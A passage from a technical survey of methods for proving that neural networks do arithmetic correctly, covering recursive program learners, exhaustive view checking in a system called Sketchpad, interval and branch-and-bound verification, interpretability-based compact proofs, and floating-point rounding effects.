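next digit of a + next digit of b + carry = digit written + 10 × new carry

Multiplying this by 10ᵏ and combining it with the claim for k columns gives the claim for k + 1. After the last column, the written digits and the final carry make up the full sum.

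This network never receives the rest of the sum, so it can't treat the same column differently in another sum, as a network that reads the whole sum might. If each step could also read earlier steps, no finite test would be enough, as Mohsenvand's counterexample showed.

### Learned recursive programs

*Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) used this idea to prove that trained Neural Programmer-Interpreters were correct. These networks learn to carry out a procedure on a scratch pad. For addition, the scratch pad has one row for each of the two numbers, one for the carries and one for the answer. The network reads one cell from each row and chooses the next action, such as writing a digit or moving one cell to the left.

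In the original design, the addition procedure loops over the columns, and the network carries an internal memory, a list of real numbers, from one column to the next. This memory could depend on how many columns the network has processed, so correct behaviour on 100 columns doesn't prove correct behaviour on 101. Cai and colleagues changed the training examples so that the procedure adds one column, moves left and then calls itself to add the rest. The interpreter resets the memory to zero at every call, so it is zero at the start of each column.

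Each call now takes a fixed number of actions, and only finitely many sequences of observations can occur within one. The statement to prove is:

for every valid sequence of observations within one call, the network's next action = the correct program's next action

To list the valid sequences, Cai and colleagues started from the network's possible observations at the beginning of a problem, used a correct reference program to work out which observations could follow each action, and continued until they had every case. They then chose a set of problems that together produce all these sequences, ran the trained network on them and found that every action matched the reference program's. The same method worked for two sorting procedures and for a procedure that orders the nodes of a graph.

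Ordinary tests would not have revealed the recursive adder's advantage. After training on 200 examples with at most three digits, the recursive adder and the loop were both right at every length Cai and colleagues tried, up to 5,000 digits. When they trained on only five one-digit sums, the recursive version could solve long sums made up of columns it had trained on, such as 822 + 233, but the loop could not. The gap was larger for one of the sorting tasks. After training on lists of two numbers, the loop correctly sorted 6.7% of random three-number lists and no eight-number lists, while the fully recursive version sorted every list they tried, up to 90 numbers long.

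The proof depends on the list of cases being complete. Cai and colleagues compiled the list by reasoning about the reference program, and they warn that the network could do anything in a case the list leaves out. The training examples also spelled out every action of a procedure that people had designed, so the network did not have to discover how to add.

### A recurrent adder with a two-valued memory

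A network can keep its memory between columns and still be provably correct if that memory takes only a few values. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) found such a network for binary addition in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*. Cai and colleagues' claim that learned programs need recursion to work on all inputs therefore seems too strong.

They searched for networks with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random networks and repeatedly keeps the better ones and makes small changes to them. The score to minimise was

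size of the network in bits + bits needed to encode the training data with the network's help

The search therefore favoured small networks that fitted the data. The training data were all 400 pairs of numbers up to 20, written in binary and read one column at a time from the right. The network it found does three calculations per column:

total = first bit + second bit + carry

new carry = total ÷ 2, rounded down

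output = total − 2 × new carry

The carry starts at 0, and a column's total is never more than 3, so the carry is always 0 or 1. Each column therefore has eight possible cases, and the formulas are right in all of them. The induction over columns then proves that the network adds any two numbers correctly. For 3 + 1, or 11 + 01 in binary, the column totals from right to left are 2, 2 and 1, which give the output bits 0, 0 and 1, so the answer is 100, or 4.

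The network also got all 62,500 larger test sums right, while the best conventional recurrent network that Lan and colleagues trained on the same data scored 79.4%. But the method does not scale easily. The search kept 125,000 networks at a time and ran for 25,000 generations to find an adder with only a few units. It failed to find an exact network for a harder task, matching two kinds of brackets, although Lan and colleagues had shown that one exists by building it by hand. Their networks could also use a rounding-down function, which standard gradient training handles poorly because small changes to the function's input usually leave its output unchanged.

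### Sketchpad's sheet and its 2,446 views

Mohsenvand's Sketchpad applies the same principle to a pretrained language model with 0.8 billion parameters, far too many for anyone to work out its rule by inspecting them. The calculation is written on a sheet, a grid of cells that are each blank or hold one digit. At every step, a conventional program called the runtime shows the model a picture of three cells, called a view, and a symbol for the operation. The model outputs the result of that step, and the runtime writes it on the sheet and moves on. The model keeps no memory of earlier steps, so the view must contain everything it needs.

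The digits always have the same shape and size, so the possible views are finite in number. Mohsenvand listed all those that his procedures need:

| Operation | Contents of the view | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Add a column | carry, top digit, bottom digit | 242 |
| Multiply two digits | the two digits, carry | 1,100 |
| Add a product digit to the running total | carry, product digit, total digit | 440 |
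| Write a final carry | carry | 2 |
| Move to the next multiplier digit | that digit | 11 |
| Subtract a column | borrow, top digit, bottom digit | 242 |
| Estimate a digit of a quotient | two remainder digits, one divisor digit | 400 |
| Lower the estimate by 1 | the estimate | 9 |
| All | | 2,446 |

For addition, the carry cell is either blank or 1, and each of the other two cells is blank or a digit from 0 to 9, so there are 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 views. Of these, 200 have two digits. Another 40 have only one digit, which happens when one number is longer than the other. The last two have no digits, one with a carry and one without.

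For example, Sketchpad would add 978 + 56 as follows:

| Step | Carry | Top | Bottom | Model's output | What the runtime writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | 8 | 6 | 14 | 4, and a carry of 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 13 | 3, and a carry of 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | blank | 10 | 0, and a carry of 1 |
| 4 | 1 | blank | blank | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | blank | blank | blank | stop | nothing |

The answer is 1,034. Step 2 would look exactly the same in the middle of a 1,000-digit sum, so the model would give the same output there.

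Long sums reuse the same views many times. Nine sums of 4 to 1,024 digits produced 202 of the 242 addition views. There are exactly 202 views with two digits or none, so this is the number expected if the two numbers in each sum had the same length.

The original language model passed only 12 of the 2,446 views, and those 12 only required it to copy a digit. Mohsenvand trained the extra weights on the full list. Every 100 training steps, he measured the margin of every view and added those with low margins to the next rounds of training. He stopped only after every margin had reached 3 logits. Because the list contains every possible input, he could test the model on its training examples even if it had memorised them. This is usually a serious mistake, because a good score on training examples may not carry over to other inputs.

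### Why the views are enough

Let f(v) be the model's output for a view v, and T(v) the correct output in the table. Each step changes the sheet by the rule

next sheet = current sheet with f(v) written on it

A reference run follows the same rule with T(v) in place of f(v). Mohsenvand's Theorem 1 states that the model's run matches the reference run at every step, from every starting sheet, if and only if f(v) = T(v) for every view that comes up in a reference run.

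We can prove by induction that it is enough for f and T to agree on every view that comes up in a reference run. The two runs start with identical sheets. Suppose the sheets are still identical after t steps. The runtime then shows the same view in both runs. Since that view comes up in a reference run, f and T agree on it, and the runtime writes the same thing on both sheets. The sheets are therefore identical after t + 1 steps, and by induction after every step.

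For the converse, suppose the model is wrong on some view that comes up in a reference run. If the model's run has matched the reference run up to that point, the runtime writes different outputs on the two sheets, and the runs diverge. This direction assumes that different outputs always leave different sheets.

The theorem reduces verifying infinitely many sums to 242 checks, and verifying all of Sketchpad's procedures to 2,446. All of them passed on the laptop where Mohsenvand ran the system, and checking took 3.5 minutes. The condition is also necessary, so if the model failed on any view that the procedures use, at least one calculation would go wrong.

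A similar check can work on a language model without extra training. Mohsenvand cites Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), who tested a pretrained model on all 1,857 rules of a system that can in principle carry out any computation. Their model also received only a fixed prompt and two symbols at each step.

### What the certificate leaves out

Mohsenvand proved Theorem 1 in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The Lean proof assumes that the procedures produce only views in the table, and that the procedures give the right answer if the model makes no mistakes. Mohsenvand argues for both assumptions but has not formalised either in Lean.

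For addition, this gap is small. The layout allows only a carry and two cells that are each a digit or blank, and induction over the columns shows that the procedure is correct. Division needs more reasoning because the model estimates each digit of the quotient from the leading digits alone, and the estimate may be too high. In 4,100 ÷ 59, for example, it estimates how many times 59 goes into 410 by dividing 41 by 5, which gives 8, although the right digit is 6. The runtime then has the model multiply and subtract, and lower the estimate whenever the result is negative. A classical theorem by Knuth guarantees that the estimate is never more than 2 too high if the divisor begins with a digit of at least 5. The runtime multiplies both numbers by a suitable factor beforehand to meet this condition. An error in any of this reasoning could produce wrong answers even if the model were right on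 all 2,446 views.

Mohsenvand ran a reference version of each procedure on 1,000 random problems, and none produced a view outside the table. By the 3/n bound, up to 0.3% of such problems could still produce one. The runtime also checks every view, so it would detect an unlisted one.

However, a mistake in the layout could pass unnoticed. If the runtime placed 56 one column too far to the left, every view would still be in the table, and the system would return 1,538 instead of 1,034. An error in the table itself could also pass unnoticed, because the check only compares the model with the table. The certificate therefore depends on a correct audit of both the table and the runtime, which are short enough to audit by conventional methods.

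Longer calculations can combine several certified procedures. Mohsenvand proved that if each procedure is exact, a wrong final answer must come from a wrong table, wrong numbers given to a procedure, or a mistake in combining the procedures' results. In his algebra system, conventional code does the copying and combining, so the certificate again does not cover these parts.

Sketchpad is a preprint by a single author, who ran all its experiments. He has published the model, code, margins and Lean proofs, so others can repeat the central check in minutes. Checking the runtime would take longer because someone would have to read its code.

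### How much of the work the model does

It would be misleading to say that the model itself can add 1,000-digit numbers, because the runtime does much of the addition. The runtime lines up the digits, picks the next column and puts the carry in place for the next step. The model's part amounts to a table with 242 entries. An ordinary program could look up the same entries almost instantly, while Sketchpad takes about a tenth of a second per step.

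Mohsenvand acknowledges that the guarantee depends on a runtime that puts the steps in order. But the method does not require conventional code to make all the decisions about order. In Cai and colleagues' adder, the network chooses every action, including each move to the next column, and the surrounding code only carries it out. In Sketchpad's multiplication, the model's output also determines the next operation.

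The objection affects what we can conclude about the model, but it doesn't make the answers less reliable. If the runtime is correct, the complete system is exact. As a calculator, the system has no advantage over conventional code. Its main value is as evidence that people can verify a component with hundreds of millions of learned weights without understanding how those weights work, if the component's task has few enough cases to list.

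### Grouping internal states

Some networks read the whole input at once, so there are no separate steps to check. Testing every input may still be possible if many inputs produce exactly the same values inside the network. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used this to check their card-checksum network on all 10¹⁶ sixteen-digit strings in about 0.1 seconds.

The checksum doubles every second digit, starting with the first. If a doubled digit has two digits, it adds them together. A card number is valid if the total of all 16 resulting values is divisible by 10. In the network's first layer, each digit adds a fixed contribution to every unit, so a program can follow the running totals:

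1. Start with the values of the first layer before any digit has contributed.
2. Add the contribution of each possible first digit, and record the resulting values along with the true remainder of the checksum.
3. Do the same for the next digit, starting from each recorded state. Whenever two states are identical, keep only one.
4. After 16 digits, run the rest of the network on each remaining state and compare its answer with the true one.

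For example, card numbers that begin with 18 and 59 both have a running total of 10. The first gives 2 + 8, and the second gives 1 + 9, because 5 doubles to 10 and 1 + 0 = 1. If the network's values are also identical at this point, it will give the same answer for both whenever the same digits follow, so checking one of them is enough.

Only 145 states remained at the end, which matches the number of possible totals, from 0 to 16 × 9 = 144. If the states correspond to the totals throughout, the program has to add only about 11,000 contributions.

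The method also certified networks for ten newly invented checksums, with 10⁸ to 10¹⁴ possible strings each. To compare their certificates with ordinary testing, Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed single weights in their networks. Random tests with 20,000 inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that introduced errors, while the certificates were correct for every change.

A related method works for recurrent networks, which read their input step by step and keep a memory. One of the written networks translates DNA three letters at a time and keeps track of whether it is inside a gene. A search from its starting state found three possible memory states. Checking all 192 transitions (three states times 64 three-letter combinations) proved the network correct on DNA of any length. For Lan and colleagues' adder, the same search would find two memory states and eight transitions.

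These methods are so cheap largely because the weights are written. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that their networks use small whole numbers or simple binary fractions as weights and have few active units, so different inputs often produce exactly the same internal values. They did not study how well the certificates would carry over to trained networks, but the requirements of each method give a good indication:

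| Method | What it requires | Use on trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Enumerating inputs | a small domain | works unchanged |
| Skipping inputs that have no effect | weights of exactly zero | only if someone removes the small weights first |
| Merging identical states | internal values that coincide exactly | rarely possible |
| Searching all memory states | a memory with few possible values | possible if the design enforces this |

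The second method greatly reduced the number of checks for a network that routes internet traffic. The network's weights for 12 of the 32 address bits are zero, and the correct route does not depend on those bits either, so checking the 2²⁰ patterns of the other 20 bits covered all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible addresses. In a trained network, those weights would probably be small but not exactly zero.

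Merging states has the same problem. A trained checksum network might have a value of 10.003 after the digits 18 and 9.998 after 59. The program would have to keep these as separate states, and the number of states could grow tenfold with every digit. For this task, there may not even be a good trained network to certify. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained networks of the same design on about 10 million card numbers, and the networks did no better than guessing.

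Rounding can limit a trained network's memory to finitely many states. For example, Back de Luca and colleagues' binary adder rounds its output to 0s and 1s after each step, so a tester could check each step on every possible input. Mohsenvand cites work on "discrete neural algorithmic reasoning", which restricts trained networks to a fixed set of states so that people can prove the learned procedures correct. Without such a restriction, a tester has to group states that are close but not identical and prove that every state in a group leads to the right answer.

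## Proving error bounds from the network's weights

Range propagation can prove a property of a whole group of inputs or internal states in one calculation. A program starts with an interval that contains every value in the group. It then computes an interval that must contain each value in the next layer, and repeats this until it reaches the output. For example, the trained checksum network has nearly equal internal states such as 10.003 and 9.998, and the program could carry the interval from 9.99 to 10.01 through the remaining layers. If the resulting lower bound on the margin is positive, the network's output is correct for every state in the group.

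Many networks need only three rules:

w × [l, u] = [wl, wu] if w is positive, or [wu, wl] if w is negative

[l, u] + [m, v] = [l + m, u + v]

max(0, [l, u]) = [max(0, l), max(0, u)]

The function max(0, z) is called a ReLU. It replaces negative numbers with 0 and is the only step in these networks that isn't linear.

### A worked example

The following small network approximates x² for x between 0 and 1:

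f(x) = 0.5x + max(0, x − 0.5)

Its graph consists of two straight lines that meet at x = 0.5. It is exact at 0, 0.5 and 1 and too high everywhere else, with a maximum error of 1/16, or 0.0625, at x = 0.25 and x = 0.75.

If we propagate the whole interval from 0 to 1, the two terms each lie between 0 and 0.5, so the output lies between 0 and 1. The true value x² also lies between 0 and 1, so we can conclude only that the error is at most 1. This bound is useless, because a network that always output 0 would also satisfy it. Both ranges are correct, but they don't show which output goes with which true value.

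Smaller intervals, called tiles, fix this. On a tile from a to a + h, the output lies between f(a) and f(a + h), and the true value between a² and (a + h)². The error is therefore at most the larger of

f(a + h) − a²  and  (a + h)² − f(a)

The first is at most 1/16 + 2h, because f(a + h) exceeds (a + h)² by at most 1/16, and x² changes by at most 2h across the tile. The second is at most 2h, because f(a) is never below a². So tiles of width h always prove a bound of 1/16 + 2h or better:

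| Tiles | 1/16 + 2h | Bound computed tile by tile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2625 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.0825 | 0.0775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0645 | 0.064 |

The bound covers every real number between 0 and 1, although the program did only 100 or 1,000 small calculations.

### Tiling the inputs of a real network

In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) used tiles to prove that a network is correct within a tolerance on every input of interest, which they describe as the first such proof. Earlier verifiers checked robustness, which means that small changes to a chosen input don't change the answer, but that answer can still be wrong.

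Their network estimates a camera's sideways position and viewing angle from a simulated picture of a road. The picture has 32 × 32 pixels, but only the position and the angle vary, so they tiled this two-dimensional space instead of the 1,024-dimensional space of pictures. The method has five steps:

1. Divide the possible camera positions and angles into tiles.
2. Find the range of true answers for each tile, from l to u.
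3. Find a box of pixel values that contains every picture the camera could take from that tile.
4. Propagate the box through the network to get an output range, from l′ to u′.
5. Compute the tile's error bound, the larger of u′ − l and u − l′. The largest of these over all tiles is the bound for the whole domain.

Yang and Rinard proved that a network is accurate over most of the domain and that its error stays within a limit everywhere in it. Their proof needs a formula for which pictures each tile of the domain can produce, which exists for a simulated road but not for a real one.

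The number of tiles grows exponentially with the number of quantities that vary. If each quantity's range is split into 100 intervals, one quantity needs 100 tiles and two need 10,000. Adding two ten-digit numbers involves 20 input digits, which would need 10⁴⁰ tiles if each digit were a continuous quantity.

Digits are discrete, so a tester can choose better tiles for a network that adds. To check the units digit of a ten-digit sum, a program could fix the two units digits and let the other 18 digits take any value. Then 100 tiles would cover all 10²⁰ pairs, if the margin stays positive over each tile. But the leading column's digit depends on carries from all the other columns. If the lower nine columns all sum to 9, raising any digit in those columns by 1 starts a carry that reaches the leading column. Each of the 100 billion pairs like this needs its own tile.

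### Branch-and-bound and solvers

Verifiers can often avoid small tiles by propagating straight lines instead of constant limits. In the example, x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and over that range

0.5(x − 0.5) ≤ max(0, x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5x

Adding the network's other term, 0.5x, gives x − 0.25 ≤ f(x) ≤ x. Comparing both lines with x² proves an error of at most 1/4 on the whole interval, whereas constant limits gave a bound of 1. Before 0.5x is added, the lower line could have any slope between 0 and 1, and 0.5 gives the best bound here. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses gradients to adjust such slopes and improve the bounds.

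If the bound is still too loose, the verifier divides the problem in two. This method is known as branch-and-bound:

1. Compute a bound for the current set of inputs. If it proves the property, this part is finished.
2. Otherwise, look for an input in the set that violates the property. If there is one, the property is false.
3. Otherwise, split the set, either by cutting an input range in two or by treating one ReLU separately for negative and positive inputs. Repeat for both halves.

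In the example, splitting the ReLU once is enough to find the maximum error. If x is at most 0.5, the ReLU outputs 0 and f(x) = 0.5x. If x is at least 0.5, f(x) = 1.5x − 0.5. Comparing these exact formulas with x² gives a true maximum error of 1/16. This bound can't be proved with any finite number of tiles, because a bound computed from tiles is always larger than the true maximum.

A verifier can also give the problem to a general-purpose solver. Suppose z is the input to a ReLU and lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The solver can represent y = max(0, z) with an extra variable b that must be 0 or 1:

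y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ 0.5b,  y ≤ z + 0.5(1 − b)

These constraints force y to be 0 when b is 0 and to equal z when b is 1. The solver then searches for an input that violates the specification. If it proves that none exists, the network satisfies the specification.

Interval propagation is sound because the true output always lies within the computed range. A complete method would also always reach a verdict eventually, which interval propagation does not. For example, with only one interval, it can't determine whether the error of f is at most 0.07. Branch-and-bound is complete for ReLU networks with linear specifications if it can split every ReLU, because the network is linear once each ReLU is fixed as active or inactive.

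Complete methods can take a long time to run because each ReLU that the bounds leave undecided can double the number of cases, so 50 of them can produce about 10¹⁵ cases. Good bounds settle most cases early, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that verifying ReLU networks is hard in general even if every weight is −1, 0 or 1.

### Why breakpoints are enough for a tax schedule

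When the specification is also made of straight lines, a proof can be much simpler. Suppose the tax is 10% of income up to $10,000 and 20% of anything above that. A network gets both rates right but switches to the higher one at $10,010. We can find its greatest error by checking four incomes:

| Income | True tax | Network's output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
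| $10,010 | $1,002 | $1,001 | $1 |
| $2,000,000 | $399,000 | $398,999 | $1 |

These are the ends of the range and the breakpoints, where the slope of either function changes. Between neighbouring points both functions are straight lines, so their difference is also a straight line and is furthest from zero at one end of the interval. The error is therefore at most $1 for every income up to $2 million, including incomes with cents.

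The argument fails if the specification is curved. The network f equals x² at its breakpoints 0, 0.5 and 1, but is off by up to 1/16 between them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tax network, which has 161 parameters, suited this method because income is the only input that varies once the filing status is fixed, and each of the 32 hidden units can add at most one breakpoint. Checking all the breakpoints took less than five seconds and proved that the network, when computed without rounding error, stays within 2.1 cents of the true tax for incomes up to $2 million. Their final bound is $1.90, nearly all of it to allow for rounding error. The weights also predict that the network fails for single filers at $3,029,200, where the part that separates the two filing statuses stops working, and tests confirmed this.

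More inputs make breakpoints far more numerous. With two inputs, each hidden unit changes slope along a line, and the lines cut the plane into regions. In general, n units in one layer divide a space of d inputs into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) regions

A layer of 32 units can divide the input range into 33 regions with one input, 529 with two and about 4.1 billion with 20. Additional layers can create many more regions, and a proof would have to check the corners of every one.

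Exact arithmetic can require many breakpoints. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) considers a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs that adds m numbers modulo p. Suppose 1,000 inputs start at 0 and we change them one at a time to 1. The last digit of the total goes from 0 to 1 exactly 100 times, and each time the logit for 1 must rise above the logit for 0. Between breakpoints, the difference between the two logits is linear and can cross zero only once, so the network needs at least 99 hidden units. Networks that use sines instead of ReLUs avoid this limit because a sine function repeats.

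### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), ranks 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place, as in 2025. A tool gets 10 points for a correct verdict and none for a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong verdict.

The organisers usually don't know the right verdicts beforehand. If the tools disagree, the organisers accept that a property is false only if some tool supplies a valid counterexample. A false claim of proof can therefore go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs and searches near them for violations, and its developer describes its positive verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

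Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the networks in the previous year's contest. They range from 100 parameters to 138 million, but the size of a network says little without the property to be proved:

| Networks | Parameters | Property to be proved |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | The answer stays the same when some or all pixels of a chosen image change slightly |
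| Database and video-streaming networks | 33,000 to 37 million | Mostly, outputs stay within given limits on given input ranges |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Properties of a network with five inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The answer stays the same when each colour value of a chosen image changes by at most 1/255 |

The tools don't necessarily solve all the problems they are set. The property to be proved for the largest network is one of the weakest kinds, because a proof about slightly altered versions of one image covers a tiny part of the domain and doesn't show that the network's answer is right.

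The learned index in the second row is the closest match to arithmetic. It predicts where a database stores a record. Its specification lists input ranges and, for each one, the range in which the output must lie, much like Yang and Rinard's tiles.

Transformers are much harder to verify, because attention multiplies values that depend on the input and is therefore not piecewise linear. The transformers in the contest have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model in Mohsenvand's system, has more than 10,000 times as many parameters as these transformers.

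Progress in 2025 and 2026 came partly from better bounds. In 2025, α,β-CROWN gained a method for discarding parts of the input range where no violation is possible. According to its developers, this cut the problem size and running time by more than half on a controller stability problem.

The other advance is a more expressive format for stating properties. Until 2026, testers using the competition's standard format could not set an output limit that depends on the input, which any specification of addition needs. The designers of one benchmark got around this by adding connections that copied the network's inputs into its output. The new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, supports nonlinear operations and several networks in one property. A tester should now be able to state directly that a network's output is within 0.5 of a × b, although a verifier would still have to prove it.

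### Proofs based on how a network works

The methods so far don't rely on understanding the algorithm a network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether this understanding makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, identical except for their random starting points, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. Because there are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, they could also find the true accuracy by running every one.

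In these networks, the attention head gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4 times for every increase of 1, so the largest number gets the most weight. The head then copies that number to the output.

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that this bound is never higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs. The table shows four of the 102 variants, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks.

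| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also take worst cases for separate parts | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof relies on the fact that an attention head takes a weighted average. If a wrong answer beats 40 on the input 12, 40, 7, 25, for example, it must also beat 40 on some simpler input that has the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other value, such as 12, 40, 12, 25. So the program only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. This makes the proof about four million times shorter, but the proven accuracy falls because one failure on a simplified input counts against every input that depends on it.

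The shortest proofs avoid checking three numbers together. They bound separate parts of the network and add up the worst cases, which may not be able to occur together. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y + z, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between 0 and 0.1. The sum is z, which is never negative, but adding the separate minimums, 0 and −10, gives a lower bound of −10. Gross and colleagues close most of this gap by taking the second part's average over z, −y + 0.05, subtracting it from the second part and adding it to the first. The first part is then always 0.05 and the second is at least −0.05, so the bound is 0. In their networks, this raised the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

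Small errors that fit no pattern are a bigger obstacle. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. The simple rule "larger numbers get more weight" describes the final product very well, and the product's strongest pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. But if the program approximates each matrix separately and assumes the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way, the error bound becomes orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which makes the proof useless.

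This problem is likely to grow with the size of the network. If 10,000 independent errors of equal size add up, the total is typically about 100 times a single error, but in the worst case it is 10,000 times. A proof has to allow for the worst case unless it shows why the errors cancel, and there may be no short explanation. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for estimates of the typical case, which would not guarantee a bound on the error.

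A proven accuracy of 95.3% also allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers across the whole domain. The networks actually get about 13,000 inputs wrong on average, so no sound method could prove them fully correct.

### Modular addition and group operations

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) also tried proofs of this kind on small transformers that add modulo 59. Each transformer has about 210,000 parameters and adds all 3,481 input pairs correctly. Earlier work had shown that such networks represent numbers as angles, but not how the layer of 512 ReLUs combines them.

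Yip and colleagues found that this layer approximates the area under a curve with rectangles, roughly one per ReLU. If k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses, s is half the combined angle k(a + b), and c is a possible answer, then

∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs over a full circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum, so adding up these scores for several frequencies picks out the right answer.

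The curve's slope is at most 2, which limits how far it can deviate from the top of each rectangle. This gives an error bound for all inputs at once, computed in time proportional to the number of ReLUs plus the number of possible answers. In the network studied most closely, the proven bound was between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral, depending on the frequency. The true error was 3% to 5%, so the bound is more than ten times too loose. The bound also concerns the output of one layer and does not prove that the network adds correctly, whereas trying all 3,481 pairs does.

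In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved bounds on accuracy. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its members, subject to a few conditions. For example, the numbers 0 to 58 form a group under addition modulo 59. Wu and colleagues mainly used the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two members means doing one rearrangement after the other. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer on this task, which has 14,400 input pairs.

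Their proof compares each network with an idealised version that follows their explanation exactly:

1. Build the idealised network from the explanation and the real weights.
2. Compute its margin. Because of its symmetry, the margin is the same for every input, so one run is enough.
3. Use the differences between the two sets of weights to bound how much of this margin the real network could lose on each input.
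4. Count the inputs where the possible loss is smaller than the margin. The real network must be right on all of these.

The proof took 0.75 seconds per network on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. This advantage should grow for larger groups, since making the group ten times larger multiplies the proof's work by about 100 and the work of trying every pair by about 1,000. But the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for only 45 of the 100 networks. For about half, it guaranteed nothing, although trying every pair showed an average accuracy of 100%.

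Wu and colleagues examined the networks without a useful bound and found that many did not fit the explanation. The 55 networks that did fit had an average proven accuracy of 91.7%. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network, which described the groups of inputs that each unit treats alike, led to a bound of 0% every time.

In all three studies, trying every input was feasible and gave exact results, so it was the better method for assurance alone. The shorter proofs might help when there are too many inputs to try, but these experiments don't show that they would still give useful bounds in that case.

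### Explanations supported only by experiments

Most explanations of how networks add have no such proof. Researchers usually describe a circuit, a set of connected parts that they believe carries out the task, and test it by changing or disabling a part and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* uses experiments like these to support its account of when a small network calculates each digit, but they do not bound the error on untested sums.

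Interventions can support an explanation that is wrong. The earlier explanation of the group networks had passed several intervention tests. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network for which that explanation could not be true, and the results still supported it. They conclude that interventions can give strong evidence against an explanation but only weaker evidence for it. A proof of a tight bound, by contrast, strongly supports an explanation, but a useless bound may only mean that the proof was too crude.

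It is also hard to check whether researchers have found the right circuit. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that they know of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. They tested automatic circuit-finding methods on small transformers trained to follow circuits known in advance. Their own method scored each connection by how likely it was to belong to the circuit. In the median test case, it ranked a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it about 95% of the time. This ranking is good, but a proof would also have to account for the connections that the method ranks wrongly.

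A circuit explanation can still be the starting point for a proof. For example, one could base an idealised adder on Kruthoff's account of a transformer that adds digits in its first layer and applies carries in its second. One would then have to prove that this adder is correct and that nothing the account leaves out can change the logits enough for a wrong digit to have the highest logit.

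## Whether a proof still holds on the hardware that runs the network

Most proofs about a network's weights assume exact arithmetic, but computers round almost every result. Two machines may round differently, so the same weights can give different logits and sometimes different answers. Such a proof covers a running network only if someone also shows that rounding can't change its answers.

### Why machines disagree

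Computers store most of a network's values as floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in binary: a fixed number of significant digits multiplied by a power of two. The usual 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216. Just above that it can represent only even numbers, and 16,777,217 rounds to 16,777,216. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of addition:

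(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the first line to show that precision matters too, because 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct answer, 1.

Each logit in Mohsenvand's model is a sum of 1,024 products. A graphics processor (GPU) splits such sums among many processing units and then combines the partial results. Different devices and software libraries split the sums differently, and the same device may split them differently when the batch size (the number of inputs it handles at once) changes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) identifies batch size as the factor that makes a language model's results vary on a single GPU.

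Online services process many users' requests together, so the logits for one user's sum may depend on how many other people are using the service. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab found this to be a primary reason why most language model services seem to give inconsistent answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The outputs could differ even when the model always chose the highest-scoring symbol. The paper recommends 32-bit arithmetic to make results easier to reproduce, but many systems use 16-bit formats to save time and memory:

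| Format | Significant binary digits | Exact for all whole numbers up to |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 24 | 16,777,216 |
| float16 | 11 | 2,048 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 256 |

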